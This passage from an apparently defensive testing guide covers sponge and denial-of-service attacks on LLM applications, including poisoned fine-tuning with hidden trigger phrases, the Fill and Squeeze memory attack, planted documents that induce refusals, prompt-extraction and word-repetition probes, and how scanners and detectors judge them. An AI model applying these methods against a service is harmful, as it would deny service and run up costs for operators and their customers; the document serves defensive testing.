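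A reasoning model may need more tokens than the 4,096-token cap allows to answer an ordinary mathematical question, so reaching the cap doesn't show that it would never have stopped. Li and colleagues also reported output lengths as a share of the cap and didn't compare them with output lengths for ordinary questions, so their results don't give an amplification factor. They didn't report whether any answers were correct.

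Sponge prompts found for one model worked well on others fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data, but they mostly produced fewer than 800 output tokens on models without that fine-tuning, even other Llama models. A prompt copied from a paper is therefore a weak test of an application built on a different model.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence training doesn't need a special prompt. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that someone who controls only a few of a model's training updates can make the model use more energy and time on every input. In their tests, this almost cancelled the benefit of specialised hardware. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe the aim as increasing energy and time use while keeping the model's predictions the same.

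For language models, Manu and colleagues cite an attack called P-DoS, in which the attacker changes the fine-tuning data so that the model tends not to stop. Such a model could behave normally until a message contains a phrase chosen by the attacker. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by sending messages, so it makes more sense to search the fine-tuning data for examples with extremely long answers or no end-of-sequence token. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) considers poisoning less common in practice, because companies usually let only trusted people fine-tune their models. That restriction gives less protection to a shop that fine-tunes on messages written by its customers.

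The attacks differ in what they require and in what the researchers measured:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Tested on | Measured effect | Does the answer stay correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples | The model's internals, or only its response times | Reading and translation models, and Azure's translator | 23 to 26 times the time on most translation models | Meaningless text has no correct translation |
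| Engorgio | The model's internals | 13 open models | 1.25 to 12.6 times the length in the main results | Usually no question to answer |
| RL-GOAL | The model's replies | Four open models | 1.9 to 5.6 times the output length | Not measured |
| ThinkTrap | The model's replies | Eight open and closed models | Reached a cap of 4,096 tokens | Not measured |
| Sponge poisoning | Control of a few training updates | Neural networks on specialised hardware | Almost all the hardware's savings lost | The attacker intends it to |

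### How to run the test

To calculate amplification factors, the tester needs a separate baseline for each task. A question about an order might take 400 tokens, while a comparison of ten kettles might take 3,000. If the baseline were an average for the whole application, every legitimate comparison of kettles would look suspicious.

A test could go as follows:

1. Collect ordinary requests for each task and run each several times.
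2. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and output cap, using the values in the live application.
3. Turn off tools and start a new session for every request, so that each result comes from one model call.
4. Send the test inputs, including a plain request for endless text, some meaningless strings, and a hard puzzle. Put the puzzle in the user's message in one version and in a retrieved document in another.
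5. For every call, record the input tokens, reasoning tokens, visible output tokens, time to the first token, total time, and the reason the model stopped.
6. Repeat each input many times and report the whole distribution.

The test should include a plain request for endless text because it can achieve much of the effect of a sophisticated attack. Manu and colleagues found that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, produced an average of about 1,100 tokens in response to ordinary instructions, 3,900 to requests to babble forever, and 5,700 to EOGen's prompts. On DeepSeek-Coder, EOGen's prompts were no better on average than a few random words. Plain requests don't always work, though. When Dong and colleagues asked the Samantha model for a longer output, the average length fell from 232 tokens to 82.

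The temperature used in deployment matters because raising it can weaken or strengthen an attack. Higher temperatures weakened Engorgio on the assistant models but produced longer outputs when ThinkTrap attacked DeepSeek R1. A tester who lowers the temperature to get more consistent results might therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The stopping reason shows whether the tester has measured an output's full length. The measurement is complete if the model produced its end-of-sequence token, but if the output reached the cap, the tester knows only that it would have been at least that long. When an application's cap is low, the tester can run the same inputs on a copy with a higher cap to find out how much more output the live cap prevents.

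Time is less reliable than tokens, because other users' traffic and prompt caching affect it.

### Why one number isn't enough

The response times that Manu and colleagues measured on DeepSeek-Coder show why the whole distribution matters:

| Input | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 9 s | 25 s | 105 s | 631 s |
| EOGen prompts | 14 s | 59 s | 420 s | 629 s |

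The attack mainly lengthens the slowest 5% of calls, which start at 105 seconds for ordinary instructions and 420 seconds for the attack. It adds five seconds to the median, and it doesn't raise the maximum because an ordinary instruction also occasionally ran for more than ten minutes.

Manu and colleagues propose two further measures for comparing models. The over-generation factor is the number of output tokens divided by the model's context window, the amount of text it is built to handle at once:

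OGF = L / C

The stall rate is the share of calls that reach the output cap without producing an end-of-sequence token. They ran RL-GOAL 1,000 times on each of four models and compared it with the same base prompt without the attack text. The amplification factors below come from dividing their average lengths:

| Model | Average output, ordinary | Average output, attack | Amplification factor | OGF, attack | Stall rate, ordinary | Stall rate, attack |
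|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The attack multiplied the output of Llama-2-13B-chat by as much as that of Llama-2-7B. Manu and colleagues call the 13B model comparatively robust, which is true if the concern is endless output, but a company that had planned its capacity around replies of 369 tokens would probably care more about the increase in length.

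The over-generation factor also suits these small, older models better than a current application. Phi-3 and the Llama models have a context window of 4,096 tokens, and the researchers let them generate up to four times that many. An application that stops at the context window can never score above 1, and if the window holds a million tokens, even a very long output can have a tiny score. The largest model in this part of the study had 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of the stall rate of a large commercial model.

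### A worked example

Suppose a shop's assistant normally uses 400 output tokens, including reasoning, to answer a question about an order. A test input for the same task makes it use 32,000. The amplification factor is 32,000 / 400 = 80. At 50 tokens a second, the reply takes almost 11 minutes instead of eight seconds.

If the assistant's context window is 128,000 tokens, the over-generation factor is 32,000 / 128,000 = 0.25. The two measures describe the same call, so a report that gives "the factor" without saying which one it means could badly mislead its reader.

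The tester should then check why the model stopped. If the cap was 64,000 tokens and the model ended the output itself, the factor for that call is 80. If the cap was 32,000, the call was a stall and the factor is at least 80.

Now suppose the tester sends the input 20 times, and it uses 400 tokens in 18 runs and 32,000 in two. The median factor is 1 and the highest is 80. The average length is (18 × 400 + 2 × 32,000) / 20 = 3,560 tokens, which gives an average factor of 8.9. The tester might report:

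In 20 runs of the input, the model generated the usual 400 tokens 18 times and 32,000 tokens twice. The output cap was 64,000 tokens, and the model stopped on its own in every run.

An attacker can resend the input, so the average of 8.9 is a better guide to the total extra work than the 80, which is more useful for judging how long one call can occupy the system.

### Sponge or hard question?

A sponge input is one that someone built to waste computation, but a tester cannot tell from the token count or the reply why a person sent a message. A student who pastes a difficult proof into a shop's AI assistant may use 32,000 tokens without intending any harm, and an attacker can paste the same proof to slow the service down.

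Mistakes are unavoidable when detecting sponge inputs. A detector that treats long output as an attack will block some people with hard questions, and one that looks for strange wording will miss an attacker who writes a clear, difficult question. Reaching the output limit doesn't prove an attack either. In Dong and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-2-7B reached its 1,024-token limit in 69% of runs on ordinary inputs. In Manu and colleagues' tests, Pythia stalled more often on the ordinary prompt than under attack.

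A tester has more time than a detector and can check whether the extra work was needed. If a retrieved page contains a puzzle, the tester can remove it and repeat the question. If the assistant then gives the same answer with 400 tokens instead of 32,000, the puzzle added nothing useful. This test doesn't work when the user asks only for the puzzle to be solved, because solving it is then the task. The tester can still report that the application lets one request use 32,000 tokens, without calling the request an attack.

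### Caps on output and reasoning

An output cap doesn't depend on identifying anyone's intentions. It also limits the amplification factor to the cap divided by the ordinary output. With a cap of 2,000 tokens on order questions, the factor in the worked example falls from 80 to at most 5. Shumailov and colleagues recommended designing for a model's worst case instead of its average, and a cap is the simplest way to set a bound on the worst case.

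The cap must limit the model's reasoning as well as its visible answer. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering an expensive stage from limits on the results leaving it. An application that shortens the visible answer to 300 tokens after the model has written 30,000 tokens of reasoning saves almost no computation. However, if a single cap covers both, the model may reach it before writing any of the answer.

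A token cap cuts off some replies to ordinary users. If 1% of honest questions about orders need more than 2,000 tokens to answer, a 2,000-token cap cuts off 100 replies in every 10,000. Setting a separate cap for each task reduces the number of incomplete replies, since a shop can allow more tokens for comparing kettles than for finding a parcel.

Li and colleagues tested token caps by sending ThinkTrap prompts to their own server ten times a minute. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and with 256 tokens the server still slowed down considerably. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, but a limit that low would make the assistant useless for many questions. The server had four old consumer graphics cards and ran a basic program, so a faster one might handle the same attack with a much higher cap. Still, the test shows that a cap on each call may not protect a service with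 little spare capacity.

An application could also try to predict the length of each output and set the cap accordingly. Input length is a poor guide, because a 20-token prompt can produce thousands of tokens. A predictor trained on ordinary messages might do better, but it would be least reliable for inputs that an attacker has designed to produce unusual outputs. It would also tend to underestimate the output length for legitimate questions that are harder than they look.

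### Detecting sponge inputs

A repetition check stops an output that keeps repeating itself. Li and colleagues tested one that looked for four-token sequences that recurred too often within a moving window. It barely helped against ThinkTrap, whose outputs repeated ideas more than exact words, and the server still collapsed after several tens of attack prompts. The check also slowed the server from the start because it had to inspect every output, including those for ordinary users.

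Other detectors examine the prompt before the model runs. A perplexity filter measures how surprising the text is to a language model and rejects anything too strange. Dong and colleagues found that it would wrongly reject an unacceptable number of ordinary messages, since real people write in very varied ways. Sivaroopan and colleagues got much better results with one, as these F1 scores out of 100 show. They tested it alongside a filter that asks a language model to judge each prompt, and their own system, SHIELD:

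| Attack | Type of prompt | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent text | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | Meaningless text | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Partly meaningful | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Meaningless text | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

As expected, the perplexity filter fails on fluent attacks. The disagreement about meaningless attacks may come from the choice of harmless messages, because a filter looks better if these are tidy questions from public datasets. An F1 score doesn't show how many harmless messages a filter rejects, so a company should measure that on its own traffic.

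SHIELD checks each message in three stages. It compares the message's meaning with a database of known sponge prompts (97 milliseconds), searches the message for known attack strings (63 milliseconds), and then has a language model judge it (1,600 milliseconds). Sivaroopan and colleagues stress that the system saves time by catching attacks early, but a harmless message has to pass all three stages. If the stages run one after another, ordinary users wait an extra 1.76 seconds before the assistant starts on their question.

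To avoid blocking harmless messages, SHIELD's first stage uses a strict threshold that produced no false alarms on 100 test prompts. Even if all 100 were harmless, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% would fit that result. A lower threshold would catch more attacks early but flag more harmless questions that resemble them. The high scores should also be read with some caution because several of SHIELD's researchers also created EOGen and RL-GOAL, and the database started with samples of sponge prompts. An attacker who studied SHIELD might do better than the four attacks tested.

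When a message gets past SHIELD and produces excessive output, the system tests parts of the message on a separate copy of the model, finds the part responsible, and adds it to the database. A hard but legitimate question could trigger the same process, and SHIELD might then block customers who later ask something similar. A person should therefore review new entries before the filter uses them.

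## Testing the service for denial of service and runaway cost

To find out whether a sponge input harms other customers, the tester has to load the whole service and watch what happens to everyone else.

### How requests share a server

A server generates many replies at once to use its hardware efficiently. Some systems keep a batch of requests together until the longest reply is finished, but modern ones mostly use continuous batching, as Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. At each step, the server generates one token for every request in the batch. When a reply ends, the next request in the queue takes its place, so a question about a parcel needn't wait for someone else's essay to finish.

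Long replies still slow other replies in the batch a little, because each step takes longer when the batch contains more text. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) calls this effect of long jobs on short ones a batching externality.

Memory causes worse delays. For every token so far, the model stores numbers called keys and values, which it needs to compute later tokens. This key-value cache grows with each new token and normally stays in graphics memory until the reply ends. One of Sheng and colleagues' test servers had room for 10,000 tokens, enough for 19 requests of 512 tokens each. Two requests that had each grown to 4,000 tokens would leave room for only three 512-token requests.

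With vLLM's default settings, if the first request in the queue doesn't fit into memory, the server won't admit the requests behind it either, even if they would fit. If the replies already in progress need more memory than is available, the server removes the newest one and has to redo the work on it later.

### Attacking the server instead of the model

Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that continuous batching weakens most earlier sponge attacks. An attacker's long reply fills one place in the batch, and the server keeps admitting other requests to the remaining places. When 50% to 75% of the requests to their vLLM server were attacks designed to produce endless output, other users waited 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens took about 7% longer.

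Their own attack, Fill and Squeeze, targets the memory. The attacker first requests enough long replies to fill the cache, which blocks the queue. The attacker then sends shorter requests that repeatedly push the server over its limit, so the server keeps removing half-finished replies and redoing them. The attacker times these requests by watching the delays between tokens, which show how busy the server is.

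The table shows how long ordinary users waited for their first token, on average, during different attacks on a single graphics card. LoopLLM makes a model repeat itself, and ExtendAttack makes it reason at length by encoding parts of the question:

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | 0.10 s |
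| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 3.46 s | 1.07 s |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 10.55 s | 13.29 s |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 s | 97.83 s | 5.31 s |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 104.50 s | 16.08 s |

These results support the claim that the new attack works but weaken the claim that the older ones are harmless. ExtendAttack alone made Gemma's users wait about 80 times as long as usual, and on the DeepSeek model it did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain requests. Continuous batching seems to protect other users only until the memory is full, and an attack that produces enough long replies can fill it without special timing.

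The delay was also uneven across requests, which the averages don't show. With plain requests on Qwen, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited at least 400 seconds, and these waits account for more than a third of the 11-second average. So some customers may have noticed little delay while others gave up.

Each Fill and Squeeze run in the table cost the attacker less than a dollar at the token prices Wang and colleagues assumed. The attack cost even less when the server was busy, because ordinary customers had already filled part of the memory.

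More hardware helped. An attack of fixed strength failed against a server that spread the model over eight cards. It also failed against a Llama 3.1 model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and ordinary users waited no longer than usual. Wang and colleagues doubt that such limits will last as companies offer longer contexts, but a shop's assistant rarely needs to read or write very long texts.

On SGLang, another serving program, LoopLLM made Gemma's users wait 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves memory in advance for up to 4,096 tokens of each reply, so attackers can use up the available memory sooner. A tester should therefore use the same serving software as the live application. Wang and colleagues didn't attack any live service, so their figures don't show how a large commercial provider's service would perform under attack.

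### Floods, crashes and exposed controls

According to *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI reported a partial outage of more than five hours in February 2024 after attackers flooded its services with traffic from many sources. A flood test should mix messages of different lengths and include some that exceed the context window, because OWASP lists both as ways to overload an application.

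Even refusing an overlong message takes computation, because the server may have to split it into tokens to measure its length. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a vLLM bug that let one very large input block all other requests until the server had finished splitting it. A character limit, which an application can check almost instantly, would have helped.

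Another vLLM bug was the lack of an upper limit on how many alternative replies a user could request to one message. A single request for an enormous number could use up the server's memory and crash it before the request reached the queue, according to OSV's *vLLM*. NIST's vulnerability database lists this bug under CWE-770, the code for missing limits on resources.

The project has since limited the number of replies per request. vLLM's guide for operators, *Security*, lists a default limit of 16,384 and suggests 64 or 128 for public services. Even those limits may be too high. VulDB's *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service*, an unconfirmed report, describes a request for 16 replies with detailed token probabilities that raised another user's wait for a first token from about 13 milliseconds to 18 seconds.

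Some crashes depend on which parts of the server outsiders can reach. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a bug in which a specially designed workload, sent through an optional interface, stops vLLM for all users until someone restarts the affected process. vLLM's guide says operators should never expose that interface to the internet.

The guide also warns that vLLM's access key protects only some addresses on the server. Some of the unprotected addresses let anyone who can reach them run the model, cancel other people's requests or pause the service. The tester should try these addresses on the test copy, from outside the company's network, before attempting sophisticated attacks. The guide recommends a proxy that forwards only requests to the addresses customers need.

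For known crash bugs, checking the installed version against the project's advisories is usually enough. Crashing the test copy adds little unless the company wants to know how quickly the service recovers.

### Agents that multiply calls

Each model call that an agent makes may include everything from the earlier calls. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of context and each step adds 1,000 more, the model reads almost 1.5 million tokens in total over 50 calls. Reusing cached work can reduce the cost but doesn't stop the agent from looping.

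Token use varies widely even in ordinary traffic. Khan and colleagues studied a day of traffic from 34 applications on Microsoft Copilot. Interactions with a single model call used about 5,100 tokens on average, while those with more than 50 calls used about 566,000, or 110 times as many. Almost all of those were input tokens, so a cap on output would have reduced the total very little.

To test for runaway loops, the tester can replace one of the agent's tools with a fake that always returns an error, and another with a fake that always offers another page of results. The tester then sends one ordinary question and records the number of calls, the total tokens and what stopped the agent. Two agents that can pass a task back and forth are also worth testing, since each may stay within its own limit while the pair keeps going.

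### Stolen keys

A thief with a shop's access key can send requests straight to the model provider, bypassing every limit in the shop's application. Customers may notice nothing until the provider suspends the account.

A tester can check for this without stealing anything. The shop can issue a test key with a small budget, and the tester can use it from an unfamiliar network to see whether anyone notices, how much can be spent with it and how long it takes to revoke. The tester should also look for real keys where customers might find them, such as in the code of the shop's website, and confirm that a customer's key can't be used to change its own limits.

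### Losing the service to refusals

An assistant that refuses legitimate questions is unavailable in practice, even if its servers are idle. Gu and colleagues treat this denial of action separately from latency attacks because it involves no extra computation.

An attacker may be able to deny service to customers by triggering the safety filter. Suppose someone posts a review of a kettle that includes text about making explosives. If the shop's search retrieves the review and the filter rejects the whole context, customers who ask about that kettle get a refusal. Some filters, such as SHIELD, learn from past attacks, so an attacker might also teach them to block common customer questions.

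A planted document can also make the assistant decline to answer without triggering a filter. For example, a page that closely matches questions about returns might state that the returns policy is under legal review and that nobody may discuss it. The attack is indirect prompt injection if the page contains an instruction to refuse, but a false claim alone may also make the assistant decline because it treats the claim as true.

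The tester can ask 100 ordinary questions, plant the document, ask the same questions again, then remove the document and ask them a third time. The result is the number of questions the assistant answers properly in each round. Response times don't help detect this attack and may even improve during it, because refusals are short.

If the shop checked each retrieved passage separately and dropped only the ones that failed, the kettle review wouldn't block the whole reply. This check wouldn't catch the false claim about returns, so the shop also needs to control who can add to the documents that the assistant treats as policy.

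### A worked example

Suppose an attacker sends a shop's assistant ten requests a minute, each of which produces 32,000 output tokens. They require

10 × 32,000 / 60 ≈ 5,300 tokens per second.

If the shop runs its own server, which produces 2,000 tokens a second, the backlog reaches about 12 million tokens after an hour. Clearing it would take 100 minutes, even if no new requests arrived. The attacker never exceeds a limit of ten requests a minute. An honest customer who sent ten questions a minute and got 400-token answers would need only 67 tokens a second.

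Memory may run out even sooner. If each reply takes almost 11 minutes, as in the sponge example, the service would have to write about 107 replies at once to keep up with the attack. With each reply half finished on average, the cache would need to hold 1.7 million tokens. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests on an 80-gigabyte card, the cache had room for 65,000.

If the shop instead pays a provider that can handle the load, customers may not notice a delay, but the shop pays for every token. At $10 per million output tokens, a day of the attack costs

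10 × 60 × 24 × 32,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $4,600.

The same ten requests a minute cause a denial of service if a shop runs its own server, and a denial of wallet, meaning they run up its bill, if it uses a metered account.

### How to run the test

A load test can cause an outage, so it should run on an isolated copy with the same software, model and limits as the live service. If the application uses an outside provider, the tester needs the provider's permission for heavy traffic. A cheaper option is to replace the provider with a program that returns dummy text at a realistic speed, although this tests only the shop's part of the system.

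The procedure could go as follows:

1. Agree on a spending limit, the conditions for stopping and a person who can stop the test at once. The test program should count tokens itself, in case the provider's usage figures arrive late.
2. Decide what counts as a failure, for example more than 5% of ordinary users waiting over three seconds for their first token.
3. Run realistic ordinary traffic alone, at the level of a busy day, and record how long users wait.
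4. Add one badly behaved account and gradually increase its load.
5. Repeat with different attacks, such as many short requests, a few very long ones, and the same load spread over many accounts.
6. Stop the attack and measure how long ordinary users wait until the service returns to normal.

Sheng and colleagues' isolation experiment is a good model for the fourth step. One client sent a steady 30 requests a minute, less than half the server's capacity, while another kept increasing its rate. With the researchers' fair scheduler, the steady client's waiting time hardly changed.

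The main measure is ordinary users' latency, which the tester has to record separately from the attacker's. A combined average could make the service look terrible because the attacker is waiting, or acceptable because the attacker's requests greatly outnumber everyone else's. The tester should report the average and the slowest few per cent for both the wait for the first token and the delay between later tokens. Requests that time out count as failures, because leaving them out can make a service that drops nearly everyone appear fast.

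The ordinary traffic in the test needs to resemble the application's own. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, Fill and Squeeze multiplied the wait for the first token by 76 when ordinary users sent short instructions and by 41 when they had long conversations. Later tokens, however, slowed down more in the long conversations.

### What the limits cost honest users

No single limit covers all these attacks, and each one can also stop an honest user:

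| Limit | What can still get through | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | A few very long requests | People whose task needs many short calls |
| Tokens per account | An attack spread over many accounts | People with long documents or hard questions |
| Spending per user | An attack spread over many accounts | Heavy users near the end of the day or month |
| Fair scheduling | Metered costs, and long replies already in progress | People with long jobs when the service is busy |
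| Calls per task | One very long call, or many separate tasks | People whose task needs many steps |

Request limits are easy to set up, but a low limit wastes capacity. In Sheng and colleagues' test with recorded traffic, a limit of five requests per client per minute kept waiting times similar but cut the server's output from about 779 tokens a second to 340. Higher limits recovered most of the lost output but made everyone wait longer.

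A request limit can also stop an agent partway through a task. In the Copilot data, about 27% of requests belonged to interactions with more than one model call. Khan and colleagues found that cutting off such an interaction could waste more than 30,000 tokens and leave the user without an answer. They recommend limiting whole interactions, and only when the system is overloaded.

A token budget fits the worked example better. A limit of 100,000 output tokens a day would give a customer 250 ordinary answers but an attacker only three 32,000-token replies. The application should reserve enough tokens for the longest allowed reply when each request starts, then return any unused tokens to the budget. Otherwise, an attacker could start a hundred long replies at once before any counted against the budget.

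A spending cap works in much the same way but can include input tokens and paid tools. At $10 per million output tokens, a daily cap of $1 per user allows the same 100,000 tokens. An attacker with 1,000 free accounts could still spend $1,000 a day, so the shop also needs a cap on total spending. But an attacker who uses up that total stops the assistant for everybody, which turns a denial of wallet into a denial of service. OWASP recommends that applications degrade gracefully under heavy load. The shop could switch to shorter answers or a plain search page before it reaches the cap.

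Fair scheduling changes who goes next instead of refusing anyone. Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total for each client:

total = input tokens + 2 × output tokens

When there is room in the batch, the scheduler admits a request from the client with the lowest total. A question with 400 input tokens and 400 output tokens adds 1,200 to the client's total. The attacker's request, with the same input and 32,000 output tokens, adds 64,400, about as much as 54 ordinary questions. The scheduler raises the total of a client who returns after a break, so clients can't gain priority by staying idle.

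This kept waiting times down for light users without leaving the server idle. However, the scheduler doesn't interrupt replies in progress, so an attacker's long replies can still hold memory. Khan and colleagues object that the scheduler also gives an abusive account the same share as an honest one, so an attacker with 20 accounts could claim 20 shares. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal token counts can be unfair, since many short requests and a few long ones affect the server differently. It proposes separate counters for what users experience and what the hardware does.

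Loop limits are probably the protection that disrupts honest users least, if the company sets them from its own records. In the 2024 Copilot data, only about 0.6% of requests belonged to interactions with more than ten calls, and about 0.1% to those with more than 20. A company whose agents do longer jobs will need a higher limit. An agent that reaches the limit should save its work and tell the user why it stopped, or the user may start the same expensive task again.

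Once the limits are in place, the tester should rerun the ordinary traffic without an attack and count how many requests the limits delay or refuse.

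## Running the tests: scanners, detectors and sample sizes

Many of the tests described so far require sending hundreds of messages and checking every reply. A scanner automates both. It is good at repeating known attacks, but its results depend on how it detects failures and how many attempts it makes.

### How a scanner works

A scanner's probes send test inputs to the target, which can be a bare model or a whole application. Its detectors check whether each reply shows a failure, and the scanner totals the results in a report.

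Nvidia's open-source scanner, garak, now at version 0.15.0, runs all its probes by default. It sends each prompt ten times and applies the detectors the probe specifies. It reports a failure rate for each probe and detector pair, and prints "FAIL" if even one reply failed. It saves every attempt in a file, so testers can read the replies themselves.

A broken test can make an application look safe. If a rate limit blocks most of the probes, a leak detector will probably pass the error messages because they contain no secrets. Testers should count errors separately. garak has two dummy targets, one that always returns an empty reply and one that repeats the prompt it received. Neither has anything to leak, so any leak a detector reports from them is a false alarm.

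### What the scanners test

To test for prompt leakage, garak gives the model 50 system prompts from public datasets and tries to extract them with direct requests, encoding tricks and role-playing. This shows how well the model protects prompts in general, but a shop's own prompt may be easier to extract. To test that prompt, the tester has to use it in place of the public ones or plant a canary in the live application. Promptfoo, another testing tool, has a *Prompt Extraction Plugin* that also tries to extract system prompts.

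Several tools include the word-repetition attack that once extracted memorised data from ChatGPT, but they classify it under different failures. One of garak's repetition probes tests for leaked training data, while another, which repeats tokens about a thousand times, is tagged "denial of service". Promptfoo's *Divergent Repetition Plugin* tests for both training-data extraction and denial of wallet. Giskard's *Training Data Extraction* lists repetition only as a way to extract data. A company that uses two of these tools may therefore see the same behaviour reported as a leak by one and as a cost problem by the other.

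The scanner garak tags its training-data probe with the OWASP code "llm06", apparently from the 2023 list. A tester who copied that code into a report based on the 2026 edition would misfile a data leak under excessive computation.

garak also asks models to complete passages from books and news articles or fill in missing words. This can show that a model has memorised published text, but it doesn't test for personal records.

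PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, is more of a toolkit for building tests. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, the tester runs a scenario, which combines attack strategies, datasets and scoring, against a target. In an older version, described in Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan*, "leakage" was one of seven strategies in a scenario about harmful content, alongside hate and violence. PyRIT also has detectors, called scorers, for leaked credentials and for image links, which EchoLeak used to send data out.

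Leaks between customers are harder to test with a ready-made scanner, because the scanner has no information about which customer may read which order. The tester has to set up the accounts and planted records first, and can then use a scanner to send the questions.

| Component | Failure it targets | What a clean result leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| garak, prompt extraction | Prompt leakage | The application's own prompt, by default |
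| garak, word repetition | Memorised data | Other ways of extracting it |
| garak, missing words | Memorised data | Personal records |
| garak, repeated tokens | Long or unstable output | Time, cost and other users' waits |
| PyRIT, credential scorer | Leaked keys and passwords | Addresses, and rules in other words |
| Promptfoo, prompt extraction | Prompt leakage | Personal data and cost |
| Promptfoo, repetition | Memorised data and denial of wallet | Other users' waits |
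| Giskard, repetition | Memorised data | Data from context, memory or other sessions |

These components examine only the replies to the attack, so none of them tests availability under load. Microsoft's PyRIT can run several operations at once, but the default is four, which would put little load on most services. A tester should assume that a scan hasn't covered availability unless the tool records ordinary users' waiting times.

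OWASP's AI Testing Guide gives test procedures for prompt disclosure, data leaks and resource exhaustion. It is useful as a checklist for finding what a scan has left out.

### How detectors decide

Most detectors use one of these methods:

| Method | What it catches | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A canary or password copied character for character | Misses encoded or reworded text |
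| Pattern match | Strings with a known form, such as access keys | Flags invented strings and misses secrets with no fixed form |
| Character overlap | Long passages copied with small changes | Misses short secrets and paraphrases |
| Embedding similarity | Text with a similar meaning | Flags generic text on the same subject |
| Model as judge | Paraphrases and partial leaks | Depends on the judge's instructions |

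Pattern matching is fast and takes little compute. Microsoft's *Credential Leak Scorer* describes a detector that searches for patterns, including the standard formats of several companies' access keys, without calling a model. But a model can generate a fake key in the right format, so a match needs to be checked against the real key.

Character overlap is less suitable for passwords, because the score for a leaked password depends heavily on what else the reply contains. garak calculates the share of the system prompt's four-character sequences that also occur in the reply. Suppose a system prompt has 1,000 characters, including a 12-character password. It contains 997 such sequences, only nine of which lie entirely within the password. If the model reveals the password in an otherwise unrelated sentence, those nine add less than one percentage point to the score. If the reply consists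 of the password alone, garak treats it as an excerpt and scores it 0.95.

Zheng and colleagues used embedding similarity to compare extracted prompts. It can detect a paraphrased refund policy but also gives high scores to generic descriptions of an assistant, so it is better for choosing which replies to read first than for deciding whether a prompt leaked.

A model used as a judge can handle paraphrases and context, but Microsoft notes that PyRIT's judges need one model call per score. When Microsoft (2026) began evaluating PyRIT's scorers, it found that the type of scorer mattered less than everything inside it, including the system prompt, so two testers who both report using "a PyRIT judge" may have used quite different detectors.

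It can be unclear what counts as a failure when testing sponge inputs. The repeated-token detector in garak flags any reply over 2,000 characters, as well as repeated patterns and citations that look fake. An ordinary comparison of ten kettles could easily be that long. The detector doesn't measure time or cost, so a tester who wants an amplification factor has to get the token counts separately.

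### How often detectors are wrong

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of detector changes a scanner's results. They ran garak 0.13.2 on three models and collected about 23,000 replies across 25 categories of attack. They gave the same replies to garak's own detectors, which mostly match words and patterns, and to Grok-4.1 as a judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

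To estimate which was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the replies in those 22 categories independently. The table shows how often each detector agreed with it:

| Category | garak's detectors | GPT-4o | Phi-4 | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence (word repetition) | 37% | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| Leak replay (missing text) | 88% | 61% | 57% | 79% |
| All 22 categories | 72% | 85% | 82% | 89% |

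Garak's detectors were wrong more often than right on word repetition. They did better than all three judges on leak replay, perhaps because comparing a reply with the known missing words requires no judgement. A majority vote of the three judges gave 88% overall, slightly worse than Grok alone. The best result, 89.9%, came from replacing only 17 of garak's detectors with Grok. Replacing all of them gave 89.3% and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

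These figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2, which matched one researcher's hand labels on 93% of 200 replies. Grok's perfect score on word repetition therefore doesn't mean that Grok made no mistakes. The study also limited replies to 512 tokens, so it didn't test the detectors on very long output, and some models might have started producing training data if allowed to continue.

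AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, records a word-repetition test of the model Kimi K2 in which one garak detector passed all 36 replies and the other failed all 36. The first passes a reply that only repeats the word or refuses, while the second apparently requires a refusal. If Kimi K2 repeated the word every time, both results were correct and nothing leaked, but averaging them would give a failure rate of 50%.

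In another AVID record, 202 of 256 replies from the same model failed the repeated-token test. AVID describes this as a test for leaked data, although garak tags it as denial of service. The count shows only that these 202 replies were long or repetitive, or contained citations that looked fake. Somebody would have to read the replies to find out whether any contained private data.

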